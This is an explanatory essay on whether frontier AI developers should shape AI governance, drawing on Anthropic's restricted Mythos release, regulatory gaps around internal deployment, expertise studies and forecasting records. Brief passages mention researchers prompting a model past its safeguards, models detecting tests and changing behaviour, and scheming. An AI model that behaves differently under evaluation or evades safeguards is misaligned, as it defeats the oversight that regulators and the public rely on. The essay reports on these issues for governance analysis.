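# Do frontier AI developers know best how to govern AI? Inside knowledge and the limits of outside advice

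## The claim that AI developers know best how to govern AI

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some people argue that these companies should shape the rules for AI because they understand the technology better than anyone else. Others answer that building AI is a different job from governing it, that developers have a stake in the outcome, and that outsiders know things developers do not.

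Governance means the rules, institutions and decisions that determine how people build, test, release and use a technology. It includes laws, safety standards, inspections and a company's own policy on when a model is ready for customers.

In this debate, an insider is anyone who works for a frontier developer, and everyone else is an outsider, regardless of technical skill. A lawyer in her first week at OpenAI therefore counts as an insider, but a professor who has worked on neural networks for thirty years does not. Much of the argument depends on information asymmetry, where one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other cannot see.

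### What a developer controls

A lever is a choice that changes what an AI system does or who can use it. Frontier developers have six main ones.

- Training data and method. A developer trains a model on a very large body of text and then trains it further on how to behave. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists web pages, public and private datasets and text from other models. Further training then steered the model towards the values in a document that the company calls a constitution.
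- Safeguards. Developers add controls around a finished model, notably classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. In June 2026 the company sold one underlying model as two products, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains: Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners.
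- Staged access. A developer can admit a few users first and more later, or give different users different versions.
- Release timing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that his company had waited more than six months between finishing GPT-4 and deploying it. AI Impacts (2023) collected this and other statements by the leading laboratories.
- Internal use. Staff can work with a model long before the public hears of it. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to wide internal use on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. The company's risk report on the model describes heavy use inside Anthropic for coding and for generating data.
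- Pace. A company chooses when to start training its next model and how much computing power to spend on it. At the same Senate hearing Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, though he opposed a pause of fixed length.

Outsiders can influence several of these decisions. A legislature can require tests, and a government can forbid a release. But they first have to know that there is something to act on, and internal use in particular leaves few traces that outsiders could notice.

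### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to put on general sale. During testing, the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human steering. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Attackers could use the same skill, so the company gave the model only to organizations that would use it to repair their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organizations.

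No statute or company rule required Anthropic to hold the model back. A footnote in the system card states that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written commitments on managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic made a case-by-case judgment using evidence it had produced itself. Some outsiders had that evidence too, because government bodies and other groups had tested the model at Anthropic's invitation. But in April 2026, only the developer could decide to hold the model back. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* pointed to the uncomfortable side of this, quoting the journalist Kelsey Piper's observation that a private company now held powerful means of attack on almost every well-known software project.

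The company's sole control did not last. Within weeks Anthropic proposed to admit about 70 more companies, and the White House objected on security grounds, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials reportedly also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power. The company denied any shortage in a statement carried by Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), and said it was discussing additional partners with the government. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 new organizations, after what Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes as several weeks of collaboration with partners, software maintainers and the US government.

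On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government then issued a legally binding order for Anthropic to cut off every foreign national. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. Anthropic thought the finding was minor because weaker, publicly available models could spot the same software flaws. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms on harmless coding requests. The government lifted the order on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that OpenAI had also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

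Outsiders found the weakness in Fable 5 and a government stopped the product, but building the repair required working at Anthropic. The developer's advantage is therefore narrower than the April episode suggests. It is still considerable, because the government's order removed the model from all its users, and a more targeted fix had to come from the company.

The weeks before the order also give an example of information asymmetry. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for general release of Mythos-level abilities. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public. The release is compatible with the earlier statement because Fable 5 blocks a wide range of security work, including harmless requests. On the day of release, only staff and the testers the company had admitted could judge whether the blocking was good enough.

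### What Schmidt and Amodei said in 2023

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the claim bluntly on NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023. Asked whether AI needed guardrails, he said, "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible" (Al-Sibai, *Ex-Google CEO Says We Should Trust AI Industry to Self-Regulate*). He added, "There's no one in the government who could get it right," and said he would "much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries". According to Hetzner, in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*, he worried that governments write early rules too restrictively. He wanted the key players to agree among themselves not to race to the bottom. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, disputes his claim that people outside the industry cannot understand what is possible.

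Schmidt had left Google by then, so he was an outsider in the sense used here, though one with long experience of the industry. That same month, two serving insiders, Altman and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, favoured regulation, and Semafor contrasted their views with his. Altman asked senators for an agency that could license the most capable systems and withdraw the licence, safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, and audits by independent experts. Anyone who deferred to Altman and Pichai in May 2023 would therefore have had to reject Schmidt's advice and accept a role for government.

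Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more modest case two months later. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), prepared for a Senate subcommittee, he argued that the best remedies for the risks of powerful AI often involve powerful AI. He wrote that being at the frontier put his company in a strong position to develop safety techniques "and also to see ahead and warn about risks".

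Amodei's example was a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts of whether language models could supply the harder steps in making biological weapons, the ones that textbooks and Google do not cover. The models available then could supply some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would be able to supply all of them within two to three years unless developers added protections. He gave the senators the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered a private briefing to any who wanted more. That was a reasonable precaution, but anyone relying on the public testimony had to take the conclusion largely on the company's word.

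### Three strengths of the claim

"Developers know best" can mean three things. The weak version is that developers have information that rule-makers need. The middle version is that developers are the best judges of what the rules should be. The strong version is that developers should set the rules themselves.

Amodei's testimony supports the weak version. He told the Senate what his company had seen, then asked for outside control through safety tests that a model must pass before release, overseen by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency. He thought it natural for third parties and government to lead adversarial testing where they had specialized expertise, and he accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially. He moved slightly toward the middle version by recommending particular rules, but he left the decision to Congress.

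Schmidt's three sentences address, in turn, who understands the technology, who could write good rules for it, and who should write them. Each claim needs its own argument. Even if, as he said, no one in government would get the rules right, it would not follow that the companies would, or that they would choose boundaries that cost them money when the public interest called for it. Schmidt later moved away from the strong version of his claim. Confino (2024) reports in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve* that Schmidt said in December 2024 that "government has a role" and that technologists should not be the only ones to decide, a point he credited to the late Henry Kissinger.

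Developers' more recent statements mostly combine the weak version with the middle one. When Anthropic set up a research body, the Anthropic Institute, in 2026, it wrote that the institute had "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess", and promised both candid reporting and a "two-way street" with affected workers and communities. Anthropic goes further in the institute's agenda. It had long argued that safety research needs close contact with frontier systems, and it now applies the same logic to research on security, the economy and society (Anthropic, 2026). Seeing a model early may reveal which office tasks it can do, but understanding how employers, courts and schools will respond requires knowledge of those institutions.

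Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal from June 2026, shows how the middle version works in practice. It would let government block dangerous models and would require developers to engage independent evaluators, so it gives up the strong version entirely. The rules would cover only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, and only models above a set amount of training computation. Legislators would still decide whether to adopt these thresholds, but Anthropic has done much to frame that decision by drafting them.

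Few AI companies openly defend the strong version of this claim, but in practice developers often do govern AI, because their own policies apply where no law covers a choice. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic decided who received Mythos Preview without having to argue that the decision should be its own.

### Six premises

The strong version holds only if six separate premises hold.

| Premise | What it asserts | What would make it false |
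|---|---|---|
| Access | Developers have facts that others lack. | Outsiders can learn the same facts from released models, published results or their own research. |
| Skill | Developers can interpret those facts. | Developers misread their own systems, or predict them no better than informed outsiders do. |
| Transfer | Knowing the machine means knowing how to govern it. | The success of a rule depends mainly on law, incentives and institutions, which engineers understand no better than others. |
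| Candour | Developers report what they know and act on it. | Companies withhold, soften or ignore findings that would cost them money or time. |
| Shortfall | Outsiders cannot make up the difference. | Auditors, regulators or researchers with adequate access reach judgements as good as those of insiders. |
| Authority | Knowing best entitles one to decide. | The right to make rules for others rests on consent or law, however much the rule-maker knows. |

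The weak version of the claim requires only that developers have access to inside information. The middle version says they are the best judges of how to govern AI, so it also requires that they interpret the information correctly (skill), that they understand rules as well as the technology (transfer), and that no outsider judges as well as they do (shortfall). If developers are to make the decisions as well as advise on them, the claim also requires candour and authority.

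Access and shortfall are easy to confuse. Access is the claim that developers know more than outsiders today, while shortfall is the further claim that no one could close that gap. A law that sent auditors into the companies might make shortfall false even if developers still knew more.

Developers' skill at governing AI is less certain than it looks, partly by their own account. Amodei told the Senate that the science of testing AI systems was in its infancy, and that it was hard to learn everything bad a system might do without first deploying it widely. A company can have a model and every record of its training and still not know how the model will behave once millions of people use it.

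If developers are not candid, the strong version of the claim fails, because nobody should hand a decision to a party that hides what it knows. The weak version still holds and becomes a case for compulsory disclosure, because developers still have facts that rule-makers need. Voluntary promises provide some of that disclosure. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports Anthropic's commitment to publish more detail on how far AI tools have sped up its own work, which outsiders would otherwise struggle to measure, but the company decides how much detail to publish.

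Evidence could in principle settle the first five premises, though the answers may differ by topic. Developers might know far more than outsiders about what a model can do, but no more about how it will affect the job market. Authority, however, is a question of political principle. Amodei, who has acknowledged that nobody elected him, could be right about every technical fact in his testimony and still lack the authority to make rules for other people.

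## What developers know that outsiders do not

Frontier developers plainly have facts that outsiders lack, but it is less obvious how useful those facts are to someone who has to make decisions about AI. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, offers an estimate in *How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 post he wrote with Anders. He guesses that working inside a frontier company is about as useful as being able to see 2.5 months into the future.

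### The crystal-ball estimate

Shlegeris compares a crystal ball that shows him everything he would know n months from now with a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which would give him access to private information. He asks what value of n would make the two equally useful to him if he cared only about learning things that help AI go well. His median guess is 2.5 months, close to the median view of the AI company staff he asked. He would like someone to run a proper survey.

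This measure expresses the developers' advantage as a delay. A legislature that spends a year on a bill can tolerate a delay of 2.5 months, but the same delay can cover the whole period in which outside advice about a single release would have been useful. Anthropic's staff worked with Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it.

The number applies to Shlegeris himself, who is unusually well placed to learn what frontier companies know. He follows published research and industry rumour, talks to staff at these companies all the time, and occasionally hears what sound like leaks of important secrets. A legislative aide without those contacts knows less to begin with, so she would learn more from a job at Anthropic than he would. The number also covers only information, and leaves out other benefits of the job, such as using the newest models to speed up one's own research.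 People who can try an idea on an unreleased model also learn things that nobody has written down yet.

No single insider knows everything that developers know, because that knowledge is spread across rival companies and across departments within each. Employees know some of their own company's secrets, but the company keeps others from them. Shlegeris thinks that becoming a technical employee would close more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outside researcher like him and the company's chief executive. Employees hear about a competitor's secrets when everyone else does, although some companies are good at tracking rumours about their rivals.

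### What the private information is about

Shlegeris thinks the most important inside knowledge concerns safety training. Employees know far more than he does about how companies train current models to behave well, which problems come up, and how staff deal with them. They also know more about how companies prevent misuse. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Outsiders know very little about how frontier companies do this. He argues that the details could matter a great deal for judging whether a model might scheme, that is, pretend to share its developer's goals while pursuing others.

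Employees also see how their colleagues behave. Outsiders would benefit from knowing how a company's leaders react to evidence that a model is misaligned, and whether they would decide well under pressure. None of this is strictly secret, but it is hard to judge from outside and may differ between companies. Insiders disagree about how much their inside knowledge matters. Some employees told Shlegeris that private information about training had moderately changed their view of the risk, while others said it had made little difference.

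The second item on his list is early knowledge of what models can do. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, which is consistent with what Altman told the Senate. It also kept o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months. OpenAI was working on it under the name Q* by November 2023 and released it in September 2024. In both periods, outsiders were planning for weaker models than the ones that already existed.

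Shlegeris thinks such long gaps have become less common because competition pushes companies to release models soon after testing them. Insiders can be surprised too. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even the people who worked on it, and V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was much better than most people expected, including most staff at American AI companies.

He ranks secrets about algorithms and model design last. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and study, are not far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. That comparison makes the open developers look somewhat better than they are, because they probably trained their models partly on the output of closed ones. But he thinks no publicly known change in model design since GPT-1 matters for understanding whether a model's goals match its developer's.

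Shlegeris lists a few exceptions. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training text, and they would have helped outsiders predict progress. OpenAI was also secretive at first about using rewards to train models to reason in writing, though Shlegeris hears that it wrongly assumed other companies already knew. Outsiders have since learned most of what matters about both for safety. He would still like to know whether the training that shapes a model's final answers also shapes its written reasoning, since that would make the reasoning a poorer guide to what the model is doing.

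### How far to trust the estimate

This is one researcher's guess, and he says he is not very sure of it. An outsider can count only the secrets that came out, so a list of past examples leaves out whatever companies still keep secret. The staff he consulted could correct for this, but only for their own employers, and he does not say how many he asked.

Even so, the estimate counts against a strong version of the access premise. If a well-connected outsider is only a few months behind, developers' private information alone cannot justify leaving decisions to them. Shlegeris concludes that he currently gets enough information to make reasonable decisions.

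He expects the gap to shrink in the short term, because competition makes it hard for any company to hold back a leading model for seven months. The gap could then widen sharply if one company pulls ahead by using its own AI systems to speed up its research. A company with a secure lead has less reason to release its best models, so outsiders would learn less and less from its products about the systems its staff use. Companies also earn more from finished applications than from direct access to a model, and outsiders can learn less from an application about how the underlying model works. Gossip might also stop reaching them.

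A lag of 2.5 months would also matter more under those conditions, because more would happen in each month. Public comment might arrive after a company had made irreversible decisions. Shlegeris sees some pressure in the other direction, from employees and from laws such as California's SB 53, which requires companies to report regularly to the state on the risks of models they use internally.

### Models that never leave the company

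A regulator is worse placed than Shlegeris, because rumours and friendly conversations are a poor basis for enforcing a law. The difficulty is greatest with internal deployment, where a company uses a model in its own business and gives nobody outside access to it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how three laws and one bill deal with internal deployment.

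Regulators can learn about a model on sale without the company's cooperation, because users complain, researchers run tests, journalists write stories and competitors look for faults. None of these sources covers a model used only by staff, which may also differ from anything on sale. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and they may let an internal model change code or start training runs. An outsider who tests the public product is then testing a different system from the one that carries the most risk inside the company.

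Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in enforcement. A regulator normally first establishes that a law covers an activity, then demands information, checks compliance and enforces the rules. To establish that a law covers an internal model, the regulator needs to know how much computing power went into training it, what it can do and how staff use it. But the regulator cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

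Outsiders may not know what models a developer is running internally. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but officials would first have to know which developer to ask. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would not cover models used only inside the company, because it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer. A company could run a very capable internal model for years in breach of the bill, and officials would find out only if an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

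| Law or bill | What regulators learn about internal models | What they still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A high-level description of the company's safety process, and reports of serious incidents | Detailed test results for models that the company never puts on the market |
| California SB 53 | Confidential quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports within 15 days | The data behind the summaries, and a register of the companies covered |
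| New York RAISE Act | A register of large developers, quarterly summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours | Which internal models the registered companies run, and the data behind the summaries |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Code, training data and weights, on request | Which companies and models to ask about |

Developers must identify themselves in New York's register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, so officials can learn who the developers are. The register does not show which models those companies run internally or how capable the models are. The California and New York laws also require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Developers also decide which changes to a model are large enough to report between the quarterly summaries.

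Finding the companies is fairly easy, since few organizations can pay for frontier training and every official in Washington has heard of OpenAI and Anthropic. Finding the models is harder, because a well-known company can still run one that nobody outside has heard of. The public learned about the internal use of Mythos Preview because Anthropic chose to publish it. Kwon and Casper point out that other industries do not leave this to choice: American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins. For now, the premise that developers have access outsiders lack is strongest for internal models, largely because the law does not yet give officials a way to examine them.

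### Skill that people cannot write down

Some of what developers know is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain from practice and cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea famous in the 1960s. An outsider who could see a developer's results a quarter early would still be no better at training a model. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a paper on AI agents that learn from professionals, argues that watching experts work does not fully recover this knowledge, because any finite set of observations fits many different accounts of how the expert thinks.

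Work on AI seems to depend on skill that is hard to write down. *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (2026) cites studies in which machine learning practitioners relied on such informal know-how. An engineer who has watched many training runs may sense that one is going wrong before she can say why. A law that compels a company to hand over its records would not give inspectors that sense, and without it they might not recognize which records matter. The studies looked at machine learning in general, so they do not show how much frontier training depends on unwritten skill.

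Not everyone who deals with a technology needs the skill to build it. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) distinguish interactional expertise, which is enough to talk competently with a field's specialists, from contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the field's work. They noticed that sociologists who study a science start with no expertise in it and reach interactional expertise with time, but few ever acquire contributory expertise.

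In 1972, Harry Collins began interviewing physicists who were searching for gravitational waves, and from the mid-1990s he spent about a decade going to nearly all their conferences. He could not do the calculations, write the papers or help build the detectors. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a test of whether he understood the field anyway. A physicist asked Collins and a specialist seven technical questions, and nine other specialists read the unsigned answers. Seven of them could not tell who was who, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

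In 2015, after years of looser contact with the field, Collins ran a larger version with eight new questions. This time, astronomers from the specialists' department and social scientists who knew his work also answered. Markers who didn't know who had written each answer gave it one to four points, for a maximum total of 32.

| Who answered | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from other social scientists |
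|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Astronomers | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |

The specialists scored Collins close to the physicists and well above the astronomers, who did little better than the social scientists. Years of conversation had helped him more than a career in a neighbouring science had helped the astronomers. The last column, which matters most for governance, shows that markers who knew nothing about the field gave everyone roughly the same score, so they could not have told a real expert from a plausible amateur. An official with no expertise in AI faces the same difficulty when a company and its critics disagree about a safety test.

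This was a small exercise, with three physicists and one sociologist who had a theory to defend. It tested whether Collins could talk like a physicist, which is quite different from making decisions about physics. He also reported failing on a question about building detectors underground, where he had thought that he was right and the physicists were wrong. His answer had been correct ten years earlier, but physicists had since changed their minds about which disturbances mattered most, and he had missed the change. Collins concluded that interactional expertise fades without constant contact. AI changes faster than gravitational-wave physics did, so a regulator's knowledge probably becomes outdated sooner, though the regulator may feel just as confident.

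Collins felt the loss most in judging people. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper claiming a link between gamma-ray bursts and his earlier, disputed detections of gravitational waves. To an outsider it looked like work that might win a Nobel Prize. Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it, because the specialists no longer trusted Weber. He thought that a few phone calls could fill the gaps in his technical knowledge, but that learning whom to believe took years. Shlegeris wanted the same kind of knowledge about how trustworthy different people inside AI companies are.

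### Which expertise a regulator needs

Insiders do not always have more contributory expertise than outsiders. The new lawyer at OpenAI has none in AI, while the veteran professor outside has a great deal, though perhaps not in training models at the largest scale. Who has the expertise also depends on the question. Collins and Evans describe the sociologist Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster reached their hills. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how sheep grazed and how rainwater moved on that land. On some points they knew more than the government's scientists, who were reluctant to listen to them.

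Collins and Evans argue that two groups of experts can combine what they know as long as one group can talk competently with the other, and that the group with this ability is responsible for doing so. This describes a regulator's job well, because somebody has to combine what developers know about a model with what hospitals or software maintainers know about the places where people will use it. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) note in *Experiments with interactional expertise* that review committees and peer reviewers already work with this ability, which is called interactional expertise.

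The expertise a regulator needs also depends on what it wants to do. Stopping a product takes little expertise. The US government, for example, forced Fable 5 offline without knowing how to repair its safeguards. Weighing a company's evidence takes interactional expertise, and running independent tests or fixing a fault takes people who can do the work themselves. A regulator could hire some of those people. It might also use managers with what Collins and Evans call referred expertise, meaning that they once did hands-on work in a related field and so know what such work involves.

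Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that interactional expertise "starts to run out" as AI systems become harder to see into. Rost, who heads a small institute concerned with governing superintelligent AI, contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is opaque because its maker keeps the method secret, and any trained statistician could assess it if a court ordered the company to disclose it. Frontier models can often detect that someone is testing them and then change their behaviour. An evaluator with full access to such a model's weights and training records might still not know what it will do in ordinary use, and talking to the developers would not settle the matter.

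If a model behaves differently under test, regulators have a serious problem, but developers gain no better claim to decide, because their own tests are unreliable too. Neither contributory nor interactional expertise is then enough to assess the model. Rost recognizes this and says that the question of whether experts should govern then gives way to "whether anyone can".

The evidence for the wider pattern is thin. Rost rated six governance arrangements by himself, using his own framework, and offers the results as hypotheses. The arrangements for the most capable systems were also the youngest and weakest, so he cannot tell whether opacity or poor design caused their problems. The US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use AI had the fewest problems, and it is backed by legal powers and long experience. His comparison also suggests a limit to the pessimism,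 since officials can order a company to shut a system down without understanding how it works inside.

### The builders' own ignorance

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, challenges the skill premise on different grounds. In her 2024 TED talk, *How to Govern AI*, she says that non-experts often tell her they do not understand AI, while experts say that they do not understand it "and neither does anyone else".

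She contrasts this with most new technologies, whose builders understand thoroughly how they work. AI researchers know how to build and run their systems. But when they look inside a model, they find millions, billions or even trillions of numbers that the machine adds and multiplies together, and they lack good ways to work out what all those numbers do. That makes it hard to predict what the next model will be able to do, or even to say what the current one can do. Her advice to the public is "don't be intimidated" by the technology or by the people and companies that build it. Technologists sometimes act as though only people with deep technical knowledge may have an opinion on what to do with AI, and she thinks they are wrong.

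This is the best reply to Schmidt's claim that no one outside the industry can understand what is possible. If nobody fully understands a frontier model, full understanding cannot be a requirement for taking part in the debate. Insiders have said similar things, including Amodei in his Senate testimony.

But the argument does not show that outsiders know as much as developers. People can know little and still know much more than others. A doctor may prescribe a drug without knowing why it works and still know far more than her patient about the dose and the side effects. Likewise, a developer's staff may be unable to explain why a safeguard fails, but have watched it fail in hundreds of trials and know which requests tend to get past it.

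The lack of a theory can even increase the developers' advantage. If engineers understood their models well, they could explain them, and outsiders could check the explanation by reasoning about it. Without that understanding, most knowledge of a model comes from trying things out, and the company has had the model longest and tried the most. But an outside team with the same model and enough computing power can repeat a test and see whether it gets the same result, even if neither the team nor the company can explain it.

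Toner did not expect the ignorance to last. She thought that interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the numbers inside a model do, might help researchers understand models much better in five or ten years. One team had already found parts of a network that it could turn up or down to make the network's answers angrier or more honest. Such progress would improve developers' skill, but it would also help outsiders if the methods were public and they could use them on the same models. Until then, a senator who cannot read code can still ask a company which tests it ran, which ones the model failed, and whether anyone outside the company has repeated the tests.

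## Whether closeness to the technology improves forecasts

Lawmakers depend on forecasts because a law passed this year will mostly apply to models that nobody has trained yet, and a company's test results describe only existing models. If developers predict the course of AI better than other people, their advice deserves more weight, even if they cannot explain how their models work.

### Who came closest

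In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He graded forecasts by AI company leaders, AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting geopolitical events), as well as his own.

Almost everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts less so. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that anyone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

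Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but models reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

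Expertise was little help in predicting the biggest surprise, AI's success in mathematics. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025, so his confidence about what AI could do has held up better than his view that government could not regulate it, which he later softened.

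Todd's ranking is loose. Panel members give numbers for fixed dates, while company leaders mostly make their forecasts in interviews, often without probabilities, so it takes judgement to say that a leader was only a little too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) uses a stricter standard and gets a harsher result. It covers what the site calls "the loudest public predictions" about AI. By August 2026 it listed five of its twelve forecasts as settled, with one hit and four misses, including Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But loud predictions tend to be bold, and the site marks a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd would call it slightly optimistic.

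### Specialists against generalists

Forecasting tournaments make a fairer comparison, because everyone answers the same questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, recruited 169 superforecasters and experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology for a tournament on threats to humanity. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts. The percentages in this table are the probabilities each group gave to the outcomes that occurred.

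| Question | Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH, a mathematics test | Higher than expected | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best AI score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | Higher than expected | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY, a reading test | Higher than expected | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Achieved in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
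| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.60 | 0.32 |

The experts were clearly more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the settled questions. In both fields, the experts expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did. That optimism made their forecasts more accurate on AI, which was booming, and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, which were not. The same may be true of AI company leaders. People who always expect rapid progress will look skilled as long as progress is rapid, so the leaders' record so far cannot show whether they would notice a slowdown.

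The experts' lead on AI has since disappeared. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular AI panel about a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimates the longest software task, timed by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster expected models to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. All three groups expected models to reach between three and four hours by the end of 2026. METR measured Mythos Preview at just over three hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

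An expert in AI is not necessarily an insider, since most people who study the subject work elsewhere. The panel also allows a rough check on whether insiders forecast better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, people from industry and people who work on policy. If working in the industry greatly improved a person's forecasts, the industry group's forecasts should have stood out.

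### Why company leaders did well

Private information probably explains little of the leaders' success. Shlegeris estimated that it gave about 2.5 months of foresight, while many outsiders were wrong by years. Todd attributes his own errors to misreading a public trend. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he was unsure whether this would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new ones. He corrected this by the end of 2025, without joining a frontier developer, and his forecasts became more accurate.

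Insiders do deserve credit for finding the trend. Amodei has described how he and some colleagues at OpenAI noticed in 2019 and 2020 that models kept improving with more data and computing power. Training a model cost $1,000 to $10,000 at the time, and they predicted that the pattern would hold at a billion dollars. OpenAI published the finding in 2020, and anyone could then extrapolate the trend. In the 2022 tournament, a simple formula that continued the current trend beat the typical individual forecaster, expert or not.

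Outsiders who took the trend seriously forecast about as well as the company leaders. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, came from a small team that included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and the two raised this to about 75% once they had data up to July. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, although it also underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

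### Amodei's forecast about code

One insider forecast is specific enough to check against what happened. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* on 10 March 2025, Amodei said he thought we would be in a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". He said human programmers would still decide on the overall design and judge whether it was secure.

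The first forecast therefore came due between June and September 2025. The second, which he hedged with "may", came due in March 2026. He did not say whose code he meant.

The first forecast was far too high for the software industry as a whole. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive said AI wrote 20–30% of the code in some projects, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming. Google put AI's share of its new code at more than a quarter in late 2024 and 75% in 2026, so even a leading AI company was still below 90% after both deadlines.

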